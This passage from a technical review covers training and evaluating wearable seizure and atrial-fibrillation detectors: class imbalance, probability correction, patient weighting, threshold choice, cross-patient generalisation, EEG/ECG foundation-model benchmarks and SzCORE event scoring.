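Focal loss multiplies the log loss by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability the network gave to the correct answer and γ is usually about 2. Suppose 10,000 background windows have q = 0.99 and ten missed seizure windows have q = 0.1. With the log loss, the background contributes about 100 to the total and the seizures 23. With focal loss, the background contributes 0.01 and the seizures 19, so training concentrates on the seizures. It also concentrates on mislabelled windows, which look like bad errors and are common near the start and end of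 each seizure.

### Whether the remedies make a better detector

These methods change how often a detector raises an alarm, but the evidence that they help it separate events from background is weaker. *DRU-Mixer* (2026) reports on a network for detecting epileptic discharges, the brief spikes that occur between seizures. Replacing focal loss with the ordinary loss, or removing weighted sampling, raised precision and specificity but lowered sensitivity. Lowering the alarm threshold might have given the same sensitivity without either method.

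van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested that possibility on data from 3,369 women with an ovarian or nearby tumour, 20% of which were malignant. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Without correction and with a threshold of 0.5, it had a sensitivity of about 30% and a specificity of 96%. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE brought sensitivity to about 70% and specificity to about 75%, but so did lowering the threshold to 0.192. The area under the curve stayed at 0.79 to 0.80 throughout. In simulations with events as rare as 1%, no correction beat the uncorrected model on that measure.

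A large network has more trouble with rare events than a regression on a few features does. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested ensembles of decision trees on five general datasets, none of them EEG or ECG, and found small gains from two remedies. SMOTE raised the average area under the curve from 0.850 to 0.867, and class weights raised it to 0.861, but undersampling lowered it to 0.839. A developer should therefore use validation patients to compare any remedy with the same detector trained without it and set to a better threshold.

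### Resampling only the training patients

Resampling before the split leaks test data into training. If the developer copies each seizure window ten times and then splits the windows at random, nearly every seizure window in the test set has an identical copy in the training set. Splitting by patient prevents this for plain copies, but not for SMOTE applied before the split, which may build a training example partly from a test patient's seizure. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, a study about medical images, shows the size of the error on purely random data. The area under the curve was about 0.5, as it should be, when SMOTE was applied inside each training fold, but the models appeared to do much better than chance when it was applied before cross-validation.

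Undersampling before the split leaks nothing from the test patients, but it also removes some of their background windows, so the test measures precision at a prevalence that no wearer has. Ali and colleagues avoided this by dividing the patients first, balancing only the training part and testing on all the remaining windows, with 1 event window to every 344 background windows.

### Correcting the output probabilities

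A detector trained on balanced data learns that half of all windows contain a seizure, and its outputs are much too high for real recordings. If the developer kept each background window with probability r, and the detector outputs g, the corrected probability is

p = r·g / (1 − g + r·g)

This follows from Bayes' rule. Undersampling multiplies the odds of a seizure by 1/r in every window, and the correction multiplies them by r again. For the balanced CHB-MIT data, r is 1,985 / 683,433, or 0.0029:

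| Detector's output | Corrected probability of seizure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 22% |
| 99.7% | 49% |

The same idea applies when the wearer's prevalence differs from that of the training data. The developer multiplies the detector's odds by the wearer's odds of the event and divides by the training odds. If an AF detector trained on LTAFDB outputs 95% for someone who is in AF 1% of the time, the corrected probability is about 15%. The wearer's true prevalence is rarely known, but a rough figure helps. A seizure diary that misses half the seizures makes the odds wrong by a factor of two, which is far less than the factor of hundreds introduced by balanced training.

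The correction keeps windows in the same order, so it has the same effect on alarms as moving the threshold. It matters when a doctor or another program uses the probability itself. It assumes that the detector was accurate on the undersampled data. A common alternative is to fit a logistic curve that converts outputs into probabilities. In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) prove that the standard version can't correct even a perfect detector, because it fits the curve to the output g. Fitting it to the log-odds, log(g / (1 − g)), removes the problem.

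Liu found that the formula doesn't correct the probabilities from models trained with SMOTE, because SMOTE changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Fitting a curve on held-out data did correct them, cutting the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities from 0.061 to about 0.02. For seizure and AF detectors, the held-out data should come from separate patients and include all of their background recordings.

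### When a few patients supply most of the events

Even when the classes are balanced, some patients contribute many more seizures than others. In the CHB-MIT recordings that Ali and colleagues used, two of the 24 cases had 47 of the 175 seizures, while another had two. A loss summed over windows therefore depends heavily on those two patients, whose seizures are also unusual. When Ali and colleagues left out each case in turn, the detector found 1 of the 47 seizures from those two patients and 102 of the other 128.

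The pooled sensitivity over all 175 seizures was 59%, but the average of the 24 cases' sensitivities was 75%. Both figures are correct, but a developer who tunes on the pooled score is mostly tuning for the patients with many seizures.

AF data have the same problem because people who are always in AF supply the most AF. If the persistent cases that Zhou and colleagues found were in AF all the time and the paroxysmal cases were in AF 10% of the time, the persistent cases would supply over 90% of the AF windows. A detector trained on those recordings would learn mainly from people whom a single ECG had already identified.

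A simple remedy is to weight windows by patient. Suppose P training patients include P⁺ who have events, and patient i has nᵢ⁺ event windows and nᵢ⁻ background windows. The developer gives each event window a weight of 1 / (P⁺ · nᵢ⁺) and each background window a weight of 1 / (P · nᵢ⁻). Event and background windows then have equal total weight. Each patient with events contributes equally to the event total, and every patient contributes equally to the background total.

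Dividing by nᵢ⁺ gives too much weight to a patient with one seven-second seizure, whose one or two windows would count as much as another patient's 27 seizures. Any annotation mistake in those windows would also get a large weight. Dividing by the square root of nᵢ⁺ is a compromise. A patient with 27 seizures then counts about 3.7 times as much as one with two seizures of the same length, compared with 13.5 times without weights. The argument for patient weights is arithmetic, so developers still need to check on validation patients that the weights help.

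### How balanced and trimmed test sets flatter a detector

Many researchers shorten the test recordings as well as the training ones. Ali and colleagues report that most studies of CHB-MIT used only the 141 of 686 recordings that contain a seizure. *Systematic Assessment of Hyperdimensional Computing for Epileptic Seizure Detection* (2021) pairs each seizure with an equal length of background and excludes the minute before the seizure and up to 15 minutes after it. The exclusion keeps doubtful windows out of the background, but it also removes many likely errors, since Pale and colleagues observed that false alarms most often occur around seizures.

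Pale and colleagues trained detectors on each patient's own data, using trimmed and complete versions of the CHB-MIT dataset. The detectors found 100% of seizures on average when the data had one or ten times as much background as seizure, and 80 to 95% when it included all the background. The training data changed along with the test data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an easier test. Trimmed data can't give a realistic false alarm rate, because one false alarm in ten minutes of selected background scales up to 144 a day.

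Dan and colleagues ran the open-source entries from the 2025 challenge on other hospital datasets as well. These are the event-based F1 scores, in percent, of five entries:

| Algorithm | Siena (selected recordings) | TUH (selected around events) | SeizeIT1 (continuous) | Danish test set (continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eventNet | 53 | Used in training | 22 | 14 |
| zhu-transformer | 48 | Used in training | 11 | 19 |
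| SeizUnet | 20 | Used in training | 32 | 11 |
| DynaSD | 17 | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| eegwavenet | 13 | 15 | 1 | 2 |

Four of the five did much better on the selected recordings than on the continuous ones. SeizUnet was the exception, perhaps because its training data included SeizeIT2, a later dataset from the Leuven group that made SeizeIT1.

Part of the drop in F1 comes from seizures being rarer in the Danish recordings. On the Danish patients, eventNet found 60% of seizures and raised 20 false alarms a day. The Siena recordings have about 8.8 seizures a day, four times the Danish rate. At that sensitivity and false alarm rate, F1 would be about 31% at Siena's seizure rate and 11% at the Danish rate. The actual scores were 53% and 14%, so the Siena recordings were probably easier in other ways too.

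A developer who tests on selected recordings can also misjudge which algorithm is better. Dan and colleagues ranked the algorithms on each dataset, leaving out any trained on it, and compared each ranking with the one from the Danish test set. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.82 for SeizeIT1, 0.73 for Siena and 0.54 for the events-only TUH corpus. On SeizeIT1, 11 of 13 algorithms stayed within two places of their Danish rank.

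These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 13 or 14 algorithms, with rough 95% intervals of 0.5 to 0.9 for SeizeIT1 and 0 to 0.8 for TUH. Similar patients may also explain part of the agreement between SeizeIT1 and the Danish set, since both come from epilepsy monitoring units. Still, a team choosing between detectors for all-day use should compare them on continuous recordings.

### Choosing a threshold that has to work for someone else

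The usual procedure is to run the finished detector, including its smoothing rule, over complete recordings from the validation patients. The developer then calculates sensitivity and false alarms per day at each threshold and picks one. The challenge entry S4Seizure came in three versions that differed only in the threshold:

| Version | Sensitivity | Precision | False alarms per day | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
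| v2 | 30% | 25% | 2 | 27% |
| v1 | 49% | 19% | 7 | 27% |
| v3 | 56% | 14% | 13 | 22% |

F1 does not separate v1 from v2, although a wearer would notice the difference between seven false alarms a day and two. The threshold with the highest F1 also depends on how often the validation patients have seizures. The TUH corpus has about 43 seizures per day of recording. If the three versions kept their sensitivity and false alarm rates there, v3 would have the highest F1, at about 60%, and v2 the lowest, at about 45%. A developer who tuned on TUH would therefore choose v3, which did worst on the Danish patients. It is safer to set an acceptable number of false alarms per day, then choose the most sensitive threshold that stays within it.

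Even a well-chosen threshold can fail on a new patient, because it sits at the far edge of the background scores, where small differences between people can greatly change the number of false alarms. Suppose background scores follow a bell curve and the threshold lets through one ten-second window in 10,000, or about one a day. In a new patient whose background scores are one standard deviation higher, the same threshold lets through about 28 a day. If a patient's scores are all lower by the same amount, false alarms nearly disappear, but the detector misses more seizures.

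Real patients differ at least this much. In the leave-one-out test by Ali and colleagues, false detections ranged from none to 15 an hour.

An average false alarm rate over the validation patients hides how much the rate varies between them. Ten patients average one false alarm a day if nine have none and one has ten. A developer can require that, say, eight in ten validation patients stay within the limit on false alarms, and publish the results for the rest. This lowers sensitivity somewhat, and estimating such a share with any confidence takes a few dozen validation patients.

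## Training on many patients so that the detector carries over

Developers can try to narrow the cross-patient gap before a new patient has supplied any data. Machine-learning researchers call this domain generalisation and treat each training patient as a separate domain. Domain adaptation uses recordings from the new patient. The domain generalisation methods that need the fewest resources rescale or distort the input signal, and those that need the most start from a network already trained on recordings from thousands of people.

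### Normalising the signal

The usual method, z-scoring, subtracts a recording's mean from every sample and divides by the recording's standard deviation. This removes any constant offset or scale factor, such as the effect of a thick skull or a different amplifier. Frequencies, wave shapes and beat times stay the same. The method assumes that absolute amplitude depends more on the person than on the event.

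Suppose patient A's EEG has a typical amplitude of 20 microvolts at rest and 60 during a seizure, while patient B's has 60 at rest and 180 during a seizure. A's seizures are as large as B's resting EEG, so no single amplitude threshold works for both. Dividing each patient's amplitudes by their own resting amplitude gives both patients a value of 1 at rest and 3 during a seizure. In the earlier example of six ECG patients, z-scoring would likewise have removed most of the misleading difference in R-peak height.

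The result depends on how much signal goes into the standard deviation. For patient A:

| Standard deviation calculated over | Resting EEG | Seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Each ten-second window | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A ten-minute excerpt, half of it seizure | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| A whole day with a one-minute seizure | 1.0 | 3.0 |

*Real-Time Multi-Channel Epileptic Seizure Detection Exploiting an Ultra-Low-Complexity Algorithm–Hardware Co-Design Approach* reports that seizures often appear as sharp rises in amplitude. Normalising each window separately erases these rises. The second row is a problem for anyone who trains on recordings selected around events, such as the TUH corpus, and then runs the detector all day. Dividing by the median amplitude of the past few hours is safer, because a short seizure barely changes the median and a live device can calculate it.

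Pretrained EEG models expect different scaling, as Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues (2026) show in *NeuroAtlas*, a large benchmark. LaBraM divides every signal by a fixed 100 microvolts, which keeps differences in amplitude between patients. REVE z-scores the whole recording. BIOT divides each channel in each window by the 95th percentile of its amplitude, which hides most changes in amplitude between windows.

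There is little direct evidence that normalisation helps. Taleshinosrati and colleagues z-scored the ECG for every model they compared, so their results don't show how much it helped. They describe z-scoring the whole recording in one place and each ten-second window in another. This difference hardly matters for AF, because neither version changes the beat times.

### Augmenting the training data

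In augmentation, the developer alters training windows at random and keeps their labels, so that the network meets more varied signals than the training patients produced. The method assumes that the alteration doesn't change the correct label, and this assumption can fail:

| Alteration | What it imitates | When the label becomes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the window by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 | Different skin contact or amplifier gain | Hardly ever |
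| Add noise recorded during movement | Chewing or walking | The noise buries a faint seizure |
| Set one electrode to zero | A loose electrode | Only that electrode showed the seizure |
| Cut the window into pieces and shuffle them | Nothing real | Normal heartbeats become irregular, like AF |

Changing the gain of the training recordings adds little if the developer also normalises them, except to imitate a gain that drifts during the recording. Removing channels at random is probably the most useful alteration for wearables. The network Shayestehroodi and colleagues tested did badly on two-channel recordings, perhaps because it had trained only on 20 channels.

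These alterations help with signal shift but not with appearance shift. Adding noise to a temporal lobe seizure doesn't produce a frontal lobe seizure. Mixup, which averages two windows and their labels, does produce new patterns, but as with SMOTE, a blend of two patients' seizures may not resemble any real one. Few teams have studied whether augmentation helps detectors work on new patients. In their survey of cross-subject EEG methods, Li and colleagues list only two augmentation methods, and one needs the new person's recordings.

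### Aligning patients inside the network

The early layers of a neural network turn each window x into a list of numbers, its features z. An alignment method adds a penalty when different patients' features have different distributions. Correlation alignment (CORAL), for example, compares covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together:

loss = L_y + λ × average over pairs of training patients (i, j) of ‖C_i − C_j‖²

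Here L_y is the ordinary loss on the labels, C_i is the covariance matrix of patient i's features, and the last term adds up the squared differences between matching entries of two such matrices. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another common penalty, maximum mean discrepancy, maps two patients' features into a space with many more dimensions and compares their averages there.

This approach assumes that if the network makes the training patients' features alike, a new patient's features will match them too. Li and colleagues are sceptical. They argue that a network that had really overcome the differences between its training patients should also work on a new one, so the failures of these models suggest that the training patients' features were never truly aligned.

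Du and colleagues instead align frequencies, without using patient labels. Their network, BioFormer, divides the spectrum of each window's features into bands. It calculates five statistics for each band, including the average strength and the strongest frequency, and uses them to estimate how much to strengthen, weaken or shift the band in time. Only the loss on the event labels trains this step, so training doesn't directly reward removing information that identifies the patient. On people outside the training set, BioFormer beat 12 other networks across six biomedical datasets, with gains of up to 6 points in F1.

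### Penalising features that reveal the patient

Adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to name the patient from the features. The training windows come from K patients, and d is the number of the patient a window came from. The two losses are:

L_y = −average of w_y · [y · log ŷ + (1 − y) · log(1 − ŷ)]

L_d = −average of log p(d | z)

The first is the log loss for the event, where ŷ is the estimated probability of a seizure and w_y is the class weight. The second is low when the patient classifier names the right person. The patient classifier minimises L_d, while the layers that produce the features minimise

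L_y − λ · L_d

These layers therefore learn features that improve the event classifier's predictions and worsen the patient classifier's. A gradient reversal layer between the features and the patient classifier does this by multiplying the training signal by −λ as it passes back to the feature layers. With 20 patients, a patient classifier that gives each patient equal probability has an L_d of log 20, about 3.0. Reaching that value doesn't prove that the features contain no information about the patient, because the classifier may be too weak to find it. To check, a developer should train a new patient classifier on the finished features.

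*EEG-Based Inter-Patient Epileptic Seizure Detection* (2025) describes this design for seizures, with each training patient as one domain. *Adversarial Representation Learning for Robust Patient-Independent Epileptic Seizure Detection* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) used a variant on hospital recordings from Temple University. Two encoders split each window into a seizure part and a patient part, which must add up to the original signal, and the detector uses only the seizure part.

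Kwon, Shin and Kim (2025) report results on new patients in *Cross-Subject Seizure Detection in EEG using Foundation Model*. They pretrained a network on scalp EEG from 24 participants, using adversarial training (reversed gradients) to discourage it from encoding patient identity. They then trained and tested a seizure classifier on 78 newborns. The area under the curve was 0.83, compared with 0.69 for a network trained from scratch and 0.75, 0.79 and 0.81 for three existing EEG foundation models. The network had two other new components, and the conference abstract doesn't separate the effects of the three, so the adversarial training may account for little of the 0.02 lead over the best existing model.

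### How hiding the patient can hide the event

Suppose adversarial training or alignment succeeds completely, so that the features of patients A and B have identical distributions. Any detector that uses these features must then flag the same share f of windows in both patients. If the event fills a share π_A of A's windows, A's error rate is at least |π_A − f|, and B's is at least |π_B − f|. Adding the two gives

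error_A + error_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|

If patient A is always in atrial fibrillation and patient B never is, a training penalty on features that distinguish patients removes the irregular heartbeat. The detector's miss rate on A and false alarm rate on B then add up to at least 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

For seizures the bound is small, but errors of that size can still matter. Suppose seizures fill 1% of A's windows and 0.1% of B's. If the detector flags 0.1% of windows in both, it misses at least 90% of A's seizure time. If it flags 1% of both, B gets at least 78 false ten-second windows a day.

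Even when the event is equally common in every patient, its appearance can reveal who the patient is. A 6 Hz rhythm over the left temple may be the best sign of one patient's seizures and also identify that patient, so the penalty discourages the network from using it. Du and colleagues similarly argue that such methods can remove structure the label depends on. Lin and colleagues, however, found that removing identity made the label easier to read in datasets where the label changed within a person. Seizure datasets fit that description better than many AF datasets do. One compromise is to train the patient classifier only on background windows, which hides differences between people's resting EEG without forcing every patient to have equally many events.

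Some researchers do the opposite and teach a network to tell patients apart. Lunelli and colleagues pretrained their ECG model, xECG, partly by making it produce similar features for different recordings of the same person, and it ranked first in their own benchmark. Li and colleagues suggest that a later classifier can ignore identity more easily when the network represents it separately from the event. If so, identity harms a detector mainly when the network mixes it with the event.

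### Pretraining and what to do with the encoder afterwards

Self-supervised pretraining gives a network a task that needs no labels. In masked reconstruction, the program hides parts of a signal and the network learns to fill them in. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar features to two altered versions of the same window and different features to other windows. A foundation model can therefore train on recordings from far more people than any team of neurologists could annotate. Researchers hope that the features learned this way also help to detect events. They may not help with seizures, because nearly all EEG is background, and a network can reconstruct it well while barely representing seizures.

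A developer can turn the pretrained network, or encoder, into a detector in two ways. The first is to keep the encoder unchanged, or frozen, and train only a small classifier on its output. A classifier that just adds up weighted features is called a linear probe. The second is to continue training the encoder itself on labelled windows, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can adapt the encoder to the task, but a large network may also memorise the training patients.

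Lunelli and colleagues tested foundation models on PTB-XL, a set of hospital ECGs, using both linear probes and fine-tuning. The areas under the curve ranged from 0.867 to 0.917 with linear probes and from 0.923 to 0.931 after fine-tuning. On the MIT-BIH heartbeats, fine-tuning raised the F1 score of ST-MEM, another ECG model, from 0.436 to 0.644, but raised xECG's only from 0.674 to 0.677. Keeping the pretrained model frozen is better for comparing what the models learned in pretraining, but it can underestimate a detector that its developer intends to fine-tune.

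### Foundation models for atrial fibrillation

In August 2026, Taleshinosrati and colleagues compared nine pretrained ECG models from five families. They froze every encoder and trained the same kind of classifier, an ensemble of 300 decision trees, on its output. The table shows F1 scores in percent for five of the nine:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | AFDB | CinC2017 | CPSC2021 | LTAFDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
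| ECGFounder | 30.7 | 97.9 | 92.8 | 99.5 | 95.7 |
| ECG-JEPA | 85.4 | 91.5 | 89.4 | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| ST-MEM | 85.2 | 89.6 | 89.9 | 98.6 | 91.7 |
| CLEF-Large | 296.6 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 92.9 | 87.5 |
| HuBERT-ECG-Small | 30.5 | 62.1 | 66.8 | 93.9 | 82.7 |

A detector that flagged every window in AFDB would score 57.8%, so the lowest score there, 62.1%, is hardly useful. Model size did not help much, since the largest model scored well below one a tenth its size. Unlike the others, ECGFounder was pretrained with full supervision on a large set of clinical ECGs. The labels almost certainly included AF, so it had already been trained on a task close to the test.

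The scores don't measure transfer between datasets, because Taleshinosrati and colleagues trained and tested a separate classifier on each one. They also split the data by recording rather than by patient. People in CPSC2021 often have several recordings, so many of them were probably in both the training and test data. This may partly explain why all nine models had their highest F1 on that dataset. AFDB has only 23 usable recordings, which leaves four or five in each test group.

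Simpler detectors did about as well in published work that Taleshinosrati and colleagues cite. A support vector machine that used only a histogram of 30 RR intervals correctly classified 98.4% of windows in both AFDB and LTAFDB, compared with 98.3% and 95.5% for ECGFounder. The studies divided their data differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, it fits the earlier argument that irregular intervals carry over well between patients and that a large network therefore adds little.

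### Foundation models for seizures

In EEG-Bench, published in December 2025, Kastrati and colleagues fine-tuned three EEG foundation models on part of CHB-MIT and tested them on other children from the same dataset. They compared these models with two simple classifiers that used hand-made features. A detector that never raises an alarm has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Weighted F1 |
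|---|---|---|
| LaBraM (fine-tuned) | 0.588 | 0.986 |
| Support vector machine | 0.572 | 0.974 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.529 | 0.987 |
| BENDR (fine-tuned) | 0.501 | 0.994 |
| Neuro-GPT (fine-tuned) | 0.500 | 0.995 |

The best foundation model beat the support vector machine by only 1.6 points. Weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, ranks the two useless detectors highest because seizures fill only 0.3% of the test windows, so a detector that flags nothing scores 0.995. BENDR and Neuro-GPT expect electrode channels that CHB-MIT doesn't have, so Kastrati and colleagues had to assign its bipolar channels to arbitrary inputs. The two models may have failed more because of the channel layout than the pretraining.

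Kontras and colleagues ran a much larger test in May 2026, on seven datasets with about 1,410 patients and 9,019 seizures. Only one of the datasets, SeizeIT2, comes from a worn device. They froze every encoder, trained a linear probe on its output, and divided the data by patient. Their score is the average share of seizures found at false alarm rates from 0.1 to 100 an hour, or 2.4 to 2,400 a day, spaced on a logarithmic scale. No wearer would tolerate most of that range, so the scores are best for ranking models.

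The first two columns show scores for probes trained on other patients in the same dataset, and the last two show scores for probes trained only on the six other datasets.

| Model | Pretraining | Same dataset, average of seven | Same dataset, SeizeIT2 | Other datasets, average of seven | Other datasets, SeizeIT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroLM | EEG | 0.553 | 0.610 | 0.362 | 0.485 |
| REVE | EEG | 0.549 | 0.502 | 0.302 | 0.220 |
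| SeizureTransformer | Labelled seizures | 0.519 | 0.577 | 0.342 | 0.402 |
| Moirai-L | Time series other than EEG | 0.474 | 0.559 | 0.275 | 0.234 |
| CBraMod with random weights | None | 0.440 | 0.467 | 0.334 | 0.322 |

CBraMod averaged 0.440 both with pretraining and with random weights. A network with random weights still turns the signal into many features, and a linear probe can pick out the useful ones. Seven of the 11 EEG foundation models did no better than the untrained network, and only NeuroLM and REVE clearly beat it. Moirai-L, which had never trained on EEG, beat eight of the 11. These differences are often smaller than the variation between groups of test patients. Kontras and colleagues tried random weights for only one design, so pretraining may have helped some of the others more than this comparison suggests.

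Without labels from the test dataset, the models kept only 55 to 76% of their average scores, and all scored below the 0.440 that the untrained network reached with such labels. REVE scored below the untrained network even when neither had those labels. A linear probe can use only information that is linearly readable from the encoder's output, so fine-tuning might change this ranking.

*Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) also warns about how researchers compare such models. According to its title, one set of published improvements disappeared under a fairer test.

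### When the pretraining data include the test patients

*A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) is one of the few papers to count exactly how many people appear in both the TUH seizure corpus and pretraining recordings from the larger Temple archive. Of the 206 people in its study, 30 also appeared in the pretraining data, and they supplied at most 12% of the windows of known seizure types. Pretraining used no seizure labels.

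*NOMAD-EEG* lists the overlaps for several other models:

- LaBraM pretrained on the TUH seizure corpus and on Siena.
- CBraMod and EEGMamba pretrained on the larger Temple archive, and EEGMamba also on Siena.
- REVE pretrained on the archive and on Siena, after its developers removed four evaluation datasets. The seizure corpus isn't one of the four.

The archive makes up 44% of REVE's pretraining data, according to *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026). Removing individual test datasets from the pretraining data still leaves recordings from the same hospital, with similar patients and equipment. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) distinguishes corpus overlap, where the test dataset itself was in the pretraining data, from domain overlap, where the pretraining data contained a different dataset of the same kind. Domain overlap is a legitimate benefit of pretraining,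 but it will make test results overstate how well the model works on a different kind of patient.

The most serious case in that audit is BIOT on CHB-MIT. The version tested had been trained on seizure-labeled data from most of the test subjects, and those subjects supplied 87.1% of the seizure windows in the test. A version without this overlap exists, so a reader needs to know which one a paper used.

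Overlap between unlabelled pretraining data and test data doesn't always raise scores. Kontras and colleagues found that REVE beat the untrained network by only 0.005 on the TUH seizure corpus, compared with 0.147 on Siena and 0.239 on CHB-MIT. For AF, Taleshinosrati and colleagues found none of their four test datasets in the published pretraining lists, but they can't rule out overlap for models whose developers disclosed only part of their data.

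### More patients or more hours

The earlier calculation showed that extra hours from the same people soon stop improving an estimate of a detector's performance. Extra hours also seem to add little to training, but the evidence is less direct because it comes from tasks other than seizure detection. *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026) fitted curves to the test loss of several networks as the number of people and the amount of signal per person grew. With enough people, more recording time from each one barely improved most networks. On two datasets of normal and abnormal EEGs, performance depended mainly on the number of people. On a third dataset, neither factor consistently mattered more.

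Two seizure studies used electrodes inside the skull, which give much cleaner signals than a wearable. *A foundation model with multi-variate parallel attention to generate neuronal activity* (2025) increased the number of pretraining patients from 18 to 58. On ten patients outside the pretraining set, sensitivity and F1 rose and false alarms fell. The amount of signal also grew, to almost 7,000 hours, so the gain can't be attributed to the number of patients alone. In *A Composable Channel-Adaptive Architecture for Seizure Classification*, performance rose when pretraining went from 5 to 10 patients but fell at 15. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting, because the recordings were short and too similar to each other.

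SeizeIT2 would allow a cleaner test on worn devices. Its patients wore the sensors for about 93 hours on average. A developer could train one detector on 24 hours from each of the 96 training patients and another on all the recordings from 25 of them. Each training set would contain about 2,300 hours and, at the dataset's average rate, about 175 seizures. Any large difference between the detectors' scores on the remaining 29 patients would come mainly from the number of patients in training.

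## Scoring results patient by patient

For each test patient, the detector produces a list of flagged stretches of time, and a neurologist's annotation provides a second list. Two teams can compute very different scores from the same lists because they count hits differently or combine patients' results differently.

### Counting seconds and counting seizures

Window-based scoring compares the two lists one short stretch at a time. In SzCORE, Dan and colleagues use one-second stretches, whatever the detector's window length. Event-based scoring counts each seizure as a whole as found or missed, and each detection away from any seizure as one false alarm.

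PyPI's *Library for measuring performance of time series classification*, the download page for the SzCORE scoring software, includes an invented 66-minute recording with three seizures and four detections:

| Neurologist marked (minutes) | Detector marked (minutes) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | 8 to 12 | 4 minutes |
| 30 to 35 | 28 to 32 | 2 minutes |
| 48 to 50 | 50.5 to 51 | None |
| – | 60 to 62 | None |

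The neurologist marked 660 seconds, the detector marked 630, and they agree on 360. Window-based sensitivity is 55% (360 / 660), precision is 57% (360 / 630), and F1 is 56%. Under SzCORE's event rules, the detector found all three seizures and raised one false alarm, so sensitivity is 100%, precision is 75%, and F1 is 86%.

Real detectors show equally large gaps. Dan and colleagues tested a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on the Siena scalp EEG recordings, and it found 32.9% of seizures but only 6.8% of seizure seconds. The scoring method can also change which detector looks better. In *RobustSeiz*, a small network called EEGNet had a higher F1 than EventNet on Siena when scored by events (0.51 against 0.46) but a lower one when scored by seconds (0.30 against 0.41).

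### What each SzCORE rule does to the score

**Any overlap counts.** The second detection covers two of the seizure's five minutes. If a detection had to cover at least half the seizure, the detector would have found only one of the three. Counting any overlap raises sensitivity, but it gives a one-second alarm the same credit as one that covers the whole seizure.

**A detection counts if it falls up to 30 seconds before the seizure or 60 seconds after it.** Without this tolerance, the third detection would not count, so the detector would have one more miss and one more false alarm, and F1 would be 57%. Dan and colleagues chose the tolerance because neurologists can't mark the start and end of a seizure precisely, and because algorithms often respond to subtle changes just outside the marks.

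The tolerance also makes it more likely that an alarm will detect a seizure by chance, because it widens the window in which an alarm counts from 58 seconds to 148 for a 58-second seizure. The challenge entry eegwavenet raised 237 false alarms a day, and alarms placed at random at that rate would detect about a third of all seizures. At the winner's rate of 1.34 a day, random alarms would detect 0.2%.

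**Events less than 90 seconds apart are merged into one.** If the fourth detection were six ten-second alarms with 12-second gaps, merging would make them one false alarm. Without merging, they would count as six, and precision would fall from 75% to 33%. The rule also applies to the neurologist's marks, so two seizures a minute apart count as one event, and detecting either seizure counts as detecting the event. In *RobustSeiz*, merging and splitting reduced the count from 469 seizures to 340 events in the TUH evaluation set, left Siena's 47 unchanged and raised CHB-MIT's count from 198 to 200.

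**Scoring splits events longer than five minutes into several.** Without splitting, a detector that flagged all 66 minutes would get a perfect score, with three seizures found and no false alarms. Splitting cuts its output into 14 pieces, seven of which lie away from any seizure. Three seizures found and seven false alarms give a precision of 30%. Over a full day, flagging everything produces 288 pieces. The challenge entry STORM found 99% of seizures at 290 false alarms a day, so it probably flagged nearly the whole recording. Scoring also splits long seizures, so the 16-minute seizure in SeizeIT2 would count as four events, and a detector that flagged only its first two minutes would find one of them.

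The software has to merge events before it splits them, because merging afterwards would rejoin the pieces. Dan and colleagues call their parameters "somewhat arbitrary if pragmatic" and expect some users to change them. Generous tolerances can suit a doctor who reviews recordings afterwards, but not someone who needs a carer to come during a convulsion, because an alarm 50 seconds after the seizure ended counts as a success. A detector meant to call a carer therefore needs a separate measure of delay. Three of the four detectors in *RobustSeiz* had median delays of 8 to 26 seconds after the marked start, and 26 seconds is almost half of a one-minute seizure.

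### Scoring atrial fibrillation

AF episodes last from seconds to months, so counting episodes and measuring time can give opposite verdicts. Suppose a patient has one six-hour episode in a day and four of five minutes each, 380 minutes in all. Two invented detectors process the recording:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Six-hour episode | Finds all but 10 minutes, in three pieces | Finds three hours |
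| Five-minute episodes | Misses all four | Finds all four |
| Episodes found | 1 of 5 (20%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| AF time found | 350 of 380 minutes (92%) | 200 of 380 minutes (53%) |
| Estimated AF burden (true value 26.4%) | 24.3% | 13.9% |

Detector A suits a doctor measuring AF burden, while Detector B suits a search for paroxysmal AF in someone without a diagnosis. Detector A would list three episodes where there was one, unless its developers merge detections separated by short gaps. Episode scores therefore mean little unless the paper gives the merging rule and the minimum episode length.

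Errors in burden can cancel out. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would estimate a burden of 8.8% for someone who is in AF 8.3% of the time, because the false detections make up for the missed AF. For someone who never has AF, it would estimate 1%, or 14 minutes a day. Errors also cancel between patients, since an overestimate of ten points in one and an underestimate of ten in another average to zero. Developers should report the average absolute error as well as the average error.

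### Pooling events or averaging patients

With several patients, a developer can add up everyone's seizures and false alarms and calculate one score, or calculate a score for each patient and average them. In this invented example, one patient has most of the seizures:

| Patient | Seizures | Found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
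| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Undefined | 0% |
| Pooled | 24 | 19 | 5 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Average of patients | | | | 47% | 38% or 58% | 41% |

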